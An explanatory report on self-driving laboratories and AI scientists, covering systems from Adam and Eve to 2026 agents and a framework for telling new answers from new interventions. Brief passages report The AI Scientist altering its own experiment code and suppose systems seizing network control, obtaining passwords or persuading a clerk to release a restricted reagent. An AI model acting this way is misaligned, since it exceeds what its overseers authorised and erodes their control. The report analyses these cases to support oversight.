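# Autonomous Laboratories and AI Scientists: Where New Answers Become New Interventions

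## What autonomous laboratories and AI scientists are

In an autonomous laboratory, which many researchers call a self-driving laboratory, software selects physical experiments, machines carry them out, and software analyses the results, all within a domain that people have defined. An AI scientist is a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, with some stated degree of autonomy. Its experiments may be physical or may be computer programs that it writes and runs. Both use a closed loop, a research cycle in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it.

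Ordinary laboratory automation has no such loop. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual arrangement: a scientist sets up the machine, the machine works through a fixed sequence, and a scientist analyses the results. Prediction software gives answers but does no experiments. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, which may be very useful, but it does not work with the physical protein. An autonomous laboratory or an AI scientist returns an answer (a claim, a recipe, a molecule, a design, a program) and makes interventions, meaning changes in a physical or digital environment, on the way to it.

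### The research loop

The six steps of the loop are hypothesis, experimental design, translation into instructions, execution, interpretation and revision. Colour matching is about the simplest experiment that includes all six. The task is to find how much of each dye to mix to match a target colour. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Ozgulbas and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a test case because, like much autonomous research, it requires proposing an experiment, making a sample and analysing it.

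*NIMO Controller* (2026), a paper on software that coordinates laboratory equipment, describes a small autonomous laboratory. A desktop robot arm holds an electronic pipette. One plate of small wells contains red, yellow and blue food dyes, a second plate is for mixing, and a USB camera measures colour. The target might be a particular green.

1. Hypothesis. The software holds a guess about how dye volumes turn into colour. At the start the guess is crude, perhaps no more than that yellow and blue make green.
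2. Experimental design. The software picks a mixture to try, say two parts yellow to one part blue.
3. Translation into instructions. A robot arm cannot follow "two parts yellow". A program has to turn the recipe into commands: go to the yellow well, draw up this volume, go to an empty well, release it.
4. Execution. The arm and the pipette mix the dyes.
5. Interpretation. The camera takes a picture, and software turns the picture into a number for the gap between this colour and the target.
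6. Revision. The software corrects its guess to fit the number and goes back to design, now perhaps with a little more yellow.

Somebody has to decide when a colour match is good enough. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a colour-mixing robot that its builders converted from a printer for US$1,400. As an illustrative target for demanding textile work, the paper gives a difference of 1.5 or less on a standard colour-difference scale, where zero is a perfect match. It also notes that the colour the camera records depends on the depth of the liquid, the background, the lighting and the camera, as well as on the dyes. So the interpretation step can go wrong even when every machine in the loop works perfectly.

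Other steps can fail in different ways. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King's survey of the field, describes several of these failures. A program may compile a valid design incorrectly for an instrument, a robot may issue the right command and still fail physically, and a correct statistical analysis may answer the wrong question.

The "hypothesis" in the green example is only a fitted relation between volumes and colours, which is good enough to chothe next mixture but doesn't explain the result. A fuller hypothesis would be, for instance, that two of the dyes react with each other and form something brown. Testing that takes an experiment whose result depends on whether the reaction happens, and such an experiment may be useless for getting closer to green. Much of the difference between an autonomous laboratory and an AI scientist is that the AI scientist also proposes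 and tests explanations of this kind.

An action space is the set of interventions that the interface between the software and its equipment allows. In this example, *NIMO Controller*'s laboratory offers functions for moving the arm, working the pipette and measuring colour. The software may use them to find a recipe that nobody in the laboratory would have guessed, but it cannot fetch a bottle of white paint, because no function allows that.

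### The machines that do the physical work

The arm with its pipette is a very simple liquid-handling robot, a machine that dispenses a chosen volume of liquid into a chosen container. Commercial models handle volumes too small and samples too numerous for a person to manage by hand, and some fill 96 wells at once. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) describes how people combine such machines into a workcell, a group of instruments with robots that carry samples between them and software that schedules the work. A workcell runs a pipeline that people have defined.

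A cloud laboratory is an automated facility that people use over the internet. They write an experiment as code, submit it and receive data without entering the building. In some cloud laboratories, human staff still set up the experiment and carry plates between machines. A cloud laboratory also has no closed loop of its own. In *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019) distinguish a cloud laboratory, which carries out a human operator's instructions, from a robot scientist, which also takes over forming hypotheses and designing experiments. However, a program can also submit code to a cloud laboratory, so the laboratory can supply the execution step in a closed loop run by someone else.

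Turning this equipment into a self-driving laboratory requires two kinds of software. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) identify these as the AI that proposes and designs experiments and the orchestration software that schedules instruments and keeps the data. The hardware remains the more difficult part. Fox and Martens point out that clogs, precipitates and contamination, which an experienced technician handles routinely, can stop an autonomous platform. This is one reason people still appear in accounts of laboratories described as autonomous.

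### King's four classes

King sorts scientific AI into four classes: the AI scientific assistant, the agentic scientific system, the self-driving laboratory and the AI scientist. The classes overlap, and the most useful question when judging a system is what it can change outside itself.

An AI scientific assistant searches the literature, analyses data or writes code under close human direction. It changes nothing in the laboratory. A person reads its output and decides what to do, so any intervention that follows is that person's.

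An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer. It may generate ideas, write and run code, analyse the results and draft the paper. Running a program is an intervention even when no robot is involved, because it creates and alters files, uses computing time and may start other programs. The system cannot move physical materials unless someone connects it to equipment.

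A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined, usually to optimise some quantity. It can heat, mix and measure samples thousands of times without ever forming an explicit hypothesis about why one came out better than another.

An AI scientist, in King's sense, covers the whole research loop, including forming and revising hypotheses, and its experiments may be physical or computational. The most ambitious of the four labels is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do physically. An AI scientist that experiments only by running programs has less physical reach than a self-driving laboratory that handles acid but has no scientific ideas of its own.

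Experts also disagree about where particular systems belong. King's table lists both ChemCrow, a language model with access to chemistry tools, and Coscientist as having direct control of laboratory hardware. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places Coscientist among systems that act physically, but ChemCrow among those that only reason and leave execution to people. A system's name can also differ from its classification. King classifies The AI Scientist as an agentic system because it works wholly in software and mostly makes small advances on its starting code.

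Numbered levels of autonomy have the same problem. King uses a scale from 0 to 5, and so do Fox and Martens, but they define the levels differently. King's Level 3 is a closed loop, in which the system selects and runs experiments within a fixed question. Fox and Martens use Level 3 for a cloud laboratory whose experimental strategy a human still directs, and the closed loop first appears at their Level 4. A claim of "Level 3 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale. A higher level on King's scale also doesn't mean better science, since a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial work.

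### Two lines of descent

According to King, in 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues became the first to have an AI system control laboratory equipment directly. Earlier discovery programs had worked on data that people gave them. Two later machines, Adam and Eve, set the pattern for most of what followed.

Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode which enzymes and tested them with its own robots. Its builders reported its discoveries in 2009. King regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists because it worked from explicit hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between rival ones.

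Eve had a more practical purpose, the early stages of drug discovery. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked. People first engineered strains of yeast, replacing the gene for an essential enzyme with the matching gene from a malaria parasite in one strain and with the human gene in another. A promising compound slows the growth of the strain with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene. Eve dispensed compounds onto the yeast, incubated the plates and measured fluorescence every 90 minutes. It could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day.

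Eve had three modes. In the first, it tested compounds one after another. In the second, it retested the promising ones at several doses to weed out false positives. In the third, it fitted a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and used the model to choose the next batch of 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and those with the most uncertain predictions. It then updated the model with the results. Eve had no equipment for making new molecules, so it could choose only from compounds already in its library.

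Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits that enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human one. Williams and colleagues report that the finding came from a search through some 1,600 approved drugs that used only the screening and retesting modes, not the learning loop, although Fox and Martens mention the machine learning and the malaria finding together. A robot did make the discovery, but it is weak evidence for letting a robot choose its experiments. Williams and colleagues' evidence that intelligent selection is worthwhile is an economic model comparing it with standard screening.

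King calls Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories because it searched a space of options efficiently and used its data to choose where to look next. He helped to build both machines, so he may not be a neutral judge of their place in the field's history. Fox and Martens give a similar history but add a parallel development, programmable chemistry, in which chemists wrote multistep syntheses in a programming language that a modular robot could execute. On either account, the distinction between hypothesis-led and optimising machines holds up reasonably well. A hypothesis-led machine tries to find out which explanation is right, while an optimising machine looks for the best setting and can succeed without any explanation.

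### What language models added

Adam derived its hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism, and Eve made its choices using a regression on chemical structures. Each system did one kind of work, and adapting it to another subject would have meant rebuilding much of its software. From 2023, research groups began adding large language models to the loop. These models can read papers and equipment manuals, propose hypotheses in ordinary language, write code for instruments and examine the results.

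A model that only answers questions does none of this on its own. It has to become a language-model agent: a large language model run repeatedly with tools, so that it can plan, act, read the outcome and act again. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the harness, the surrounding software that decides what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it must stop. E is the environment, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. In the colour-matching laboratory the model would propose volumes, the harness would offer the pipette and camera functions, the environment would be the plates and dyes, and the user would be whoever asked for green.

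The formula separates how well M reasons from what the system is allowed to do, which people often confuse. A weak model may hold broader credentials than a brilliant one. Replacing the model changes how well the system chooses, while changing the harness can change the options it chooses from. Zhu and Cai find that, up to August 2026, the evidence for wider interfaces was more convincing than the evidence that agents finish their work reliably, recover from errors and stay within their authority.

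Coscientist, built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, was an early example of the new pattern. It combined the language model GPT-4 with document search, code execution and instrument control, and it planned and ran chemical reactions. (Co-Scientist, with a hyphen, is a later system in which several agents debate biomedical hypotheses.) King notes that such an agent reduces the amount of software people must write for each task but makes errors more serious. A false command can break an instrument or create a hazard, which is worse than the nuisance of a false sentence.

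Later teams have responded by giving the language model only part of the work. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where a logic program finds patterns in structured biological data and the language model then designs experiments and translates them for the robots. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's goal into instructions for one automated workstation. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the system checks its own instructions for errors and a person reviews them before anything runs. The robot carried out two of the five test experiments in full.

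*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap from July, was sceptical that these loops are fully closed. Among the systems it surveyed, those that reasoned most independently still needed people to run the physical experiments, and those that completed the loop without human help did so only on computers. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a preprint review from August, describes the full cycle in biomedicine as still often anecdotal and attributes much of the problem to the cost of checking. A computer can verify a candidate in mathematics at almost no cost, while a biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

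Two projects from the autumn of 2026 have since narrowed the gap. The Japanese news column *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose agents plan experiments on DNA and coordinate more than 20 types of instrument. *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports on a month of work by Google and the company Molecule.one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's platform Maria came up with the research idea themselves, and a robotic laboratory tested it. People still worked in both laboratories. Chemists changed the Gemini plan before the first run and later worked out why most of that run had failed.

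The division of labour in the main systems looks like this:

| System | Year | Field | Who or what ran the experiments | What people still did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2009 | Yeast genetics | Robots | Supplied yeast strains and consumables | Sparkes and colleagues |
| Eve | 2015 | Drug discovery | Robots | Engineered the yeast tests, supplied the compounds | Williams and colleagues |
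| Coscientist | 2023 | Chemistry | Laboratory hardware under software control | Supplied the research idea | King; IT之家 |
| A-Lab | 2023 | Inorganic materials | Robots | Set the list of target materials | King; IT之家 |
| SAMPLE | 2024 | Protein engineering | Robots | Defined the search space | King |
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | Machine-learning research | Computers | Provided the initial code | King |
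| Co-Scientist and Robin | 2026 | Biomedicine | Mainly people | Ran the experiments and judged the hypotheses | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Chalmers yeast system | 2026 | Yeast biology | Robots, with some manual steps | Selected hypotheses for testing, set boundaries | The Brighter Side of News |
| AutoDNA | 2026 | DNA synthesis and data storage | Automated instruments | Refilled reagents, maintained the machines | 中村 |
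| Gemini with Maria | 2026 | Organic chemistry | Robots, with some checks by chemists | Revised the plan, diagnosed a failure | IT之家 |

### Surprising answers and surprising actions

A loop can surprise its builders with its findings or with its actions. Eve's finding about TNP-470 was surprising, but the machine pipetted, incubated and measured exactly as its designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how The AI Scientist altered the code that ran its own experiments in ways that its developers had not planned.

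A surprising answer may be false, or true and dangerous in the wrong hands, but there is usually time to repeat the experiment or withhold the result before anyone acts on it. A surprising action has already happened by the time someone reads the log, and its effects do not depend on the quality of the final answer. The concern with actions is what the interface allowed and whether anyone meant to allow it. So at each step of the loop, one has to ask whether the machine produced only a new answer or also a new way of acting and, if it acted in a new way, who permitted it.

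## Telling a new answer from a new intervention

Anyone who has to judge a loop can do it in four steps.

1. List the action space as it stood before the first experiment: every operation, material, tool and kind of access (to files, networks or accounts), with the range that the interface allows for each. The date matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, write the options open to a system at step t as A(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of its actions and observations up to then. A reagent may run out, a gel may set in the tube or a technician may plug in another instrument, and the options are then different from those on the first morning.
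2. Record what the system did. Chen and colleagues want the record to include the information it used, the tools it called, the constraints that software checked and the specification that the machines finally executed. Zhu and Cai want evidence from outside the model's own account, which in the colour-matching laboratory means the pipette's log and the camera's pictures. Omissions belong in the record too, since a skipped washing step can change a result as much as an added one.
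3. Classify each novelty. A new setting is an untried value or combination of values within a procedure people have already fixed. A new procedure is an untried sequence of operations, each of which was already permitted. A new means is an operation, material, tool or access that was not in the action space at the start, whether people added it or the system took it.
4. Note who authorised it, and what they thought they were authorising. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority from the operator who approves steps on its behalf, and both from people who bear the consequences without having agreed to anything. An operation can also be available without anyone having authorised its use, for example because a programmer forgot to remove a test function.

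The three-way classification in step 3 is this report's own and is not standard in the field, though older ideas about creativity, experiment and AI safety support parts of it.

Suppose people have fixed the procedure in the colour-matching laboratory: put dyes in a fresh well, photograph it and compare it with the target. If nobody has tried seven parts yellow to two parts blue, that ratio is a new setting. If the software may also arrange the steps, it might photograph a well, add one more drop of blue to the same well and photograph it again. That is a new procedure, although it uses only what the arm and the camera could already do. White dye would be a new means if a technician put a bottle on the bench and wrote a function for it. Control of the room lights would also be a new means if the software found that it could dim them over the network. Step 4 is easy to answer for the technician's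 bottle but not for the lights. It is fairly common for people to add means in real work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 received further means partway through a campaign of laboratory experiments.

"New" here means new to this loop. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea psychologically novel if it is new to whoever had it, and historically novel if nobody had it before. White dye is new to the loop, although every painter knows about it. A claim of discovery needs historical novelty, but being new to the loop is enough for judging whether a system has gone beyond what its overseers considered.

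### Three kinds of interface

The interface determines which kinds of novelty can occur without anybody changing anything.

The narrowest interface is a fixed list of settings. Ten ingredients, each at one of five levels, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 recipes. At 10,000 tests a day, roughly the rate of the drug-screening robot Eve, testing them all would take two years and eight months. But all the recipes follow one procedure, which a chemist can review once. The combinations of ingredients are also easier to review than the recipes. If one of the five levels is zero, there are only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different sets of ingredients (excluding the empty well) and 45 different pairs. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of interface as the most common entry point for autonomous work on soft materials such as gels, polymers and colloids.

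A wider interface lets the system combine permitted operations into sequences. With twelve operations (dispense, heat, shake, filter, measure and so on) and eight steps, there are 12⁸ = 429,981,696 possible procedures, which would take nearly 118 years to run at Eve's rate. If each operation also has one setting with five values, there are 60⁸, or about 168 trillion. Most of these procedures would be useless, such as measuring an empty plate eight times.

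The number of possible procedures grows just as fast on real equipment. Chen and colleagues reproduce a calculation for a system that makes a series of injections, where *n* injections allow 4ⁿ sequences and 100ⁿ options. At 32 injections, trying everything would take up to about 10⁴⁷ years. In soft matter, the sequence and timing of the steps can also change the result, even when the nominal formulation is the same. So a new procedure can produce something that no change of settings would have.

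A reviewer can read the twelve operations and their 144 ordered pairs, though not all 430 million procedures, and can forbid, say, heating immediately after sealing. This catches hazards that arise from two consecutive steps, but misses those that need three steps, or two steps separated by harmless ones.

The widest interface is free code, which King reports in both Coscientist and The AI Scientist. Counting the possible programs doesn't help a reviewer. A 1,000-character program written with the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard is one of about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ possible strings, but most of those strings don't run, and a short one that does may download a much longer program. The useful limits are outside the code, on which files the program can open, which machines it can reach, and whose password it has.

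| Interface | What the system chooses | Size in the example | Novelty possible without changing the interface | What a reviewer can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of settings | Values | 9,765,625 recipes, one procedure | New settings | The procedure and the sets of ingredients |
| Sequences of permitted operations | Steps and their order, often values too | 429,981,696 procedures | New settings and procedures | Each operation and short runs of operations |
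| Free code | Any program the computer will run | No useful bound | New settings and procedures, and possibly new means | Accounts, network access and other limits around the program |

A wider interface is not a sign of a better or safer scientist. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory that runs only approved procedures behind physical interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent with unrestricted network access and credentials, even if the agent's work looks less consequential.

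### Rich domains

These counts cover what the machine may do, but not what may happen as a result. A concept from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the safety of advanced AI, helps with the latter. *Rich domain*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and its known mechanics don't let us easily rule out that some event will occur or that some goal can be reached.

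Chess shows why the second condition is needed. Another Arbital page, *logical game*, describes a universe reduced to a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. That game is enormous but not rich, because every strategy in it consists only of legal moves. A real game of chess is rich because players can also try to win in other ways. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives examples such as annoying the opponent, moving pieces when nobody is looking and bribing the referees.

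A laboratory with a fixed list of settings may still produce unfamiliar chemistry. It is easy to limit the machine's movements so that the pipette draws from only ten bottles. It may be impossible to limit the chemistry that results, because nobody has made most of the ten million possible mixtures.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't predict the program's moves but knows it won't reach out and upset the table. Similarly, we may not be able to predict the next recipe from an optimiser that picks dye volumes, but we know its next action will be to pour the dyes.

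A system doesn't need superior intelligence to do this. Yudkowsky notes that a system can be less competent than a person overall and still surprise people, because it searches a part of the space of options that they find hard to handle. He also describes a strong version, in which the system relies on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. For example, someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not understand why it should cool a house. This is a problem for step 4 of the procedure, because a person who approves a plan without being able to tell what it would achieve has authorised it only in a weak sense.

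The Arbital pages are informal, some are unfinished, and they were written with far more capable systems in mind than a dye-mixing robot. Their general claim that nearly everything in the real world affects nearly everything else does not mean that every effect gives usable control. In Arbital's own example, a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon but gives nobody any usable control over it. The pages contain no laboratory cases, but one old example in *rich domain* is close to laboratory work. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the better ones, was used to produce a clock circuit, and it did so by forming a radio out of transistors. If each connection was permitted, a log of commands would have contained only new settings, even though the circuit had in effect acquired a receiver. A list of actions can therefore miss a new capability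 if the people who wrote it don't understand what the actions can make.

### New ideas and new tools

Boden's main distinction seems at first to match the classification. In exploratory creativity, a thinker follows the rules of an existing space of ideas and finds new ideas within it. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of those rules, allowing ideas that could not have occurred before. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Kekulé changed the rule by closing the string, which opened up the chemistry of aromatic compounds.

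New settings and new procedures resemble what Boden calls exploration, and new means resemble what she calls transformation. The resemblance is limited because Boden's spaces contain ideas, while an action space contains operations. A chemist could transform an idea without new means, for example by proposing that benzene is a ring and testing the proposal with existing glassware. Conversely, a laboratory may buy a new instrument and use it to confirm what everybody expected.

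Boden is more useful on borderline cases. She admits that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something newly possible, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial. Suppose the interface allows a heater to reach 80 °C and an engineer raises the limit to 95 °C. The new temperature was outside the original action space, so by the definition it is a new means, though a minor one, even if it looks like just another setting. Classifying it this way is useful because it leads us to ask who raised the limit.

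A harder problem is the argument, which Boden attributes to Geraint Wiggins, that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, because a system that changes its rules is exploring a space of possible rules. She replies that exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged and transformation doesn't. The argument still has some force for free code. A program that writes itself a new tool has only combined permitted instructions, so one could call the tool a new procedure. The sensible test is whether the tool can reach anything that was not on the original list, such as another computer, an instrument or someone's account. If it can't, even a clever tool is a new procedure.

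### What it takes to intervene

The word "intervention" has a stricter meaning in the philosophy of causation, which James Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The starting point is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. "In the right way" is the difficult part. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring one on. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where X is the reading and Y is the storm,

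P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

The reading carries information about the weather when somebody observes it, as in the left-hand statement, but not when somebody sets it, as in the right-hand one, because the needle then no longer depends on air pressure.

Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention I that changes X to test whether X affects Y. In the colour-matching laboratory, I could be the command to the pipette, X the volume of yellow dye and Y the colour in the well.

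- I must be the only cause of X. Yellow dye left in the pipette from the last run would break this condition.
- I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The arm must not, for instance, cast a shadow over the well whenever it dispenses yellow.
- Nothing that causes I may also affect Y by another route. If the software uses more yellow in the afternoon, when the sunlight also changes, the comparison is spoiled.
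- I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, such as the volume of blue, apart from any that change because X did.

Judging a loop requires the broader sense of "intervention", which covers any change the system makes. A robot that knocks over a bottle has intervened in the laboratory, even though it has learned nothing about colour. Woodward's four conditions are a standard for whether an answer deserves belief, and an experiment may meet all of them without anybody having authorised it. They still matter for the classification because none of them mentions a person, so a machine's pour can be just as much an intervention as a chemist's.

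The philosopher of science Ian Hacking argued that intervening had been the neglected half of science. In *Experiment*, Hacking (1983) complained that philosophers constantly discussed theories but had almost nothing to say about experiment, even though Francis Bacon taught four centuries ago that we must manipulate the world to learn its secrets. King similarly treats the first AI control of laboratory equipment as a turning point because a machine could now intervene to get the observations it needed.

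### Is every untried mixture a new intervention?

Hacking's work is also the best source for an objection to the whole classification. In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), he argues that experimenters often create the phenomena that theories then explain, instead of finding them ready-made in nature. His later lecture in *The Shape of Experiment* discusses Bose–Einstein condensates, which form when certain atoms become so cold that large numbers of them share the lowest energy state. The theory dates from 1924 and 1925, but no one made a condensate until two American groups did so in 1995.

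If experiments create phenomena, calling an untried mixture "only a new setting" understates the change. The mixture may be a substance that has never existed, and the robot that makes it has done something new to the world, whatever its interface looks like. Familiar operations can still produce dangerous results. Pouring household bleach and an acidic cleaner together, for example, releases chlorine gas. A robot with both bottles on its list can do this without a new procedure, let alone a new means.

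The objection is right that every untried mixture is a new intervention. A "new setting" is one kind of new intervention, and the name shouldn't suggest that it is harmless. But the objection conflates novelty of means with novelty of consequences. Novelty of means concerns which operations the system used, on what materials and with whose access. Novelty of consequences concerns what happened afterwards. Either can occur without the other. Someone who mixes bleach with another chemical uses old means, but the consequences are a surprise if nobody has thought about the combination. A program that obtains an administrator's password and uses it only to read the time has new means but no significant consequences.

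Means and consequences are worth separating because people learn about them at different times. They can check the means before the first run, by reading the interface, and during the run, by comparing each command with the list. They have to predict the consequences from chemistry or biology, or else observe them. People who know the means can also work out limits on some consequences, even when nobody can foresee the reaction. If the pipette delivers at most one millilitre into a closed and ventilated box, a reaction that produces toxic gas is a small accident. The same reaction could be a much larger accident if the system can order the ingredients by the drum.

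This reply leaves much unsolved, because harm depends on an action's consequences, and a complete list of approved actions can still include a harmful one. Chen and colleagues propose safety rules that prohibit certain compositions and procedures, which works for known dangers. They also recommend using failed runs to learn the limits of what is feasible. That is good advice when a tube clogs, but nobody should find the limits of an explosive region that way. Reviewing all 45 pairs of ingredients would catch the bleach, but not a hazard that requires three ingredients, a particular proportion and twenty minutes of heat.

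A consequence can also become a means, as when a loop makes an unknown substance in its tenth run and uses it as an ingredient in the eleventh. The substance is a new means because it was not in the action space at the start, yet the system obtained it entirely through permitted operations. This can happen easily when the system runs sequences of operations, since "dispense from well 14" is permitted whatever well 14 now contains. If the system has a fixed list of settings, it can happen only if the interface allows a product to go back in as a starting material. The list of materials therefore has to include what the loop has made as well as what people supplied, and someone has to decide whether the loop may use its own products.

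### When people carry out the answer

A second, opposite objection is that answers can have effects as large as interventions do. If a system only recommends a drug and doctors prescribe it, the world changes at least as much as when a robot moves a few drops of dye. On this view, answers and interventions are two routes to the same effects, and separating them understates the influence of systems that act through people.

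Answers often have larger effects than experiments do, because anyone can copy a recipe, including people the laboratory would not have authorised, while a robot acts only where it is. But an answer differs from an intervention in that the person who receives it can refuse it, change it or ask for more evidence. In the colour-matching laboratory, the command fixes the volume of dye, whereas a doctor who really makes the decision can prescribe something other than what was recommended.

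People sometimes carry out or approve a system's plans without really deciding anything. In some cloud laboratories, technicians carry plates between machines because the submitted code requires it, which makes them part of the execution step. A supervisor who approves every plan within seconds is not much different. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that people have effective control. Better evidence is how many of the system's proposals people rejected or altered, and whether they had the time and knowledge to do so. If they never reject a proposal, the system's output should be classed as an action rather than an answer.

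Output meant to influence what its reader does can also be a new intervention. Arbital's list of ways to win at chess includes bribing the opponent, and offering a bribe takes only words. A system that writes to a supplier and persuades the clerk to send a restricted reagent has produced only text, but it has gained a new way to act.

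## Forming the hypothesis

A new hypothesis is an answer that changes nothing by itself, but it determines which experiments look worth doing. In some laboratories, software goes straight from the hypothesis to an experiment that nobody has individually approved. How this happens depends on where the hypothesis comes from. Some systems infer it from stored facts, some use language models to generate and criticise ideas, and some fit equations to data while an instrument is running.

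### Logical inference: Adam

Biologists may know that an organism has a certain enzyme without knowing which gene encodes it. Sparkes and colleagues call such an enzyme "locally orphan". Adam, a robot that King's group built to experiment on yeast, looked for the genes that encode these enzymes.

Adam reasoned by abduction, which works backwards from a fact to something that would explain it. Suppose B is the background knowledge and O is a fact that B can't account for. The program looks for a hypothesis h, consistent with B, such that

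B ∧ h ⊨ O

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Here O could be the fact that yeast carries out some reaction, and h the claim that a particular gene encodes the enzyme for it. Several genes may fit equally well, so abduction gives a list of suspects that somebody, or something, still has to test.

The group first demonstrated the approach in 2004, the year before it commissioned Adam's full robotic system. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) notes that this demonstration covered only 17 genes in the pathway that makes aromatic amino acids. The group tested the method by having the program fill gaps in a description of the pathway with links between genes and enzymes that biologists already knew.

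For the discoveries reported in 2009, Adam used a logical model of yeast with about 1,200 genes and worked as follows.

1. It searched the model for enzymes that take part in yeast metabolism but have no gene assigned to them.
2. For each one, it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and collected their protein sequences from a public database.
3. It searched the yeast genome for the most similar sequences.
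4. It treated each match as a hypothesis, for example that the yeast gene YER152C encodes enzyme 2.6.1.39 (the number is a standard code for the reaction).
5. It used the model to deduce a prediction: if the hypothesis is right, adding a certain nutrient should affect the growth of a strain that lacks the gene.

The robot then grew the strain without the gene and an ordinary strain, each with and without the nutrient, and measured how cloudy the cultures became. If the nutrient affected the two strains differently, that supported the hypothesis. Biologists also guess a gene's function from its relatives in other species, so this didn't require much imagination. But Adam did it systematically and paired each guess with an experiment that could prove it wrong.

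Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and its builders judged that its experiments confirmed 12 of them. People repeated the experiments for three of the 12 by hand, and Sparkes and colleagues found support for six more in the literature. Only Adam's own experiments supported the remaining three.

One of the 20 led Adam to a wrong conclusion. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 nutrients supported this. But the gene turned out to encode part of a kinase, a type of enzyme that helps regulate metabolism, and this could explain the same growth pattern. (The protein may do both jobs.) Adam's model had no way to represent control by kinases, so Adam couldn't have generated the rival explanation, however many experiments it ran. The main weakness of inference from a knowledge base is that the right hypothesis may be impossible to express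 in the system's language.

The 2024 work on Boolean matrix logic applies the same kind of reasoning to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* 90 times as complex as the 2004 pathway. Making the model larger helps only partly, though, because a larger model still contains only the kinds of relation its builders put in.

Under the earlier classification, all of Adam's experiments were new settings. Each combined a strain from the library with a nutrient from the shelf, using a growth procedure that people had fixed. People had already approved this whole class of experiments, so nobody had to review each pair of strain and nutrient.

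### Logic with a language model attached: the Chalmers system

King is also the senior author of *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Chalmers yeast system. It explains how the system forms its hypotheses before the language model takes over.

It starts from a database of about 60,000 relations, such as which yeast strains tolerate lithium poorly and which proteins interact with which chemicals. Inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit rules from facts, found 735 patterns in the database, each written as a small logic program. One pattern matches strains with reduced resistance to lithium at a stated concentration.

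The next step was to connect the patterns to something measurable. An existing dataset gives the amounts of amino acids inside thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. For each amino acid, the software fitted

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

where yᵢ is the amount of the amino acid in strain i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if strain i fits pattern j and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting method can set unhelpful coefficients to exactly zero. Every coefficient that survived became a candidate hypothesis, and there were 1,933 of them across 16 amino acids.

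In the lithium example, the coefficient for arginine was negative, so strains that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain less arginine. Low arginine might cause the sensitivity or, like the barometer's fall, only accompany it, so the system proposed a test of whether adding arginine would restore resistance. (It didn't.)

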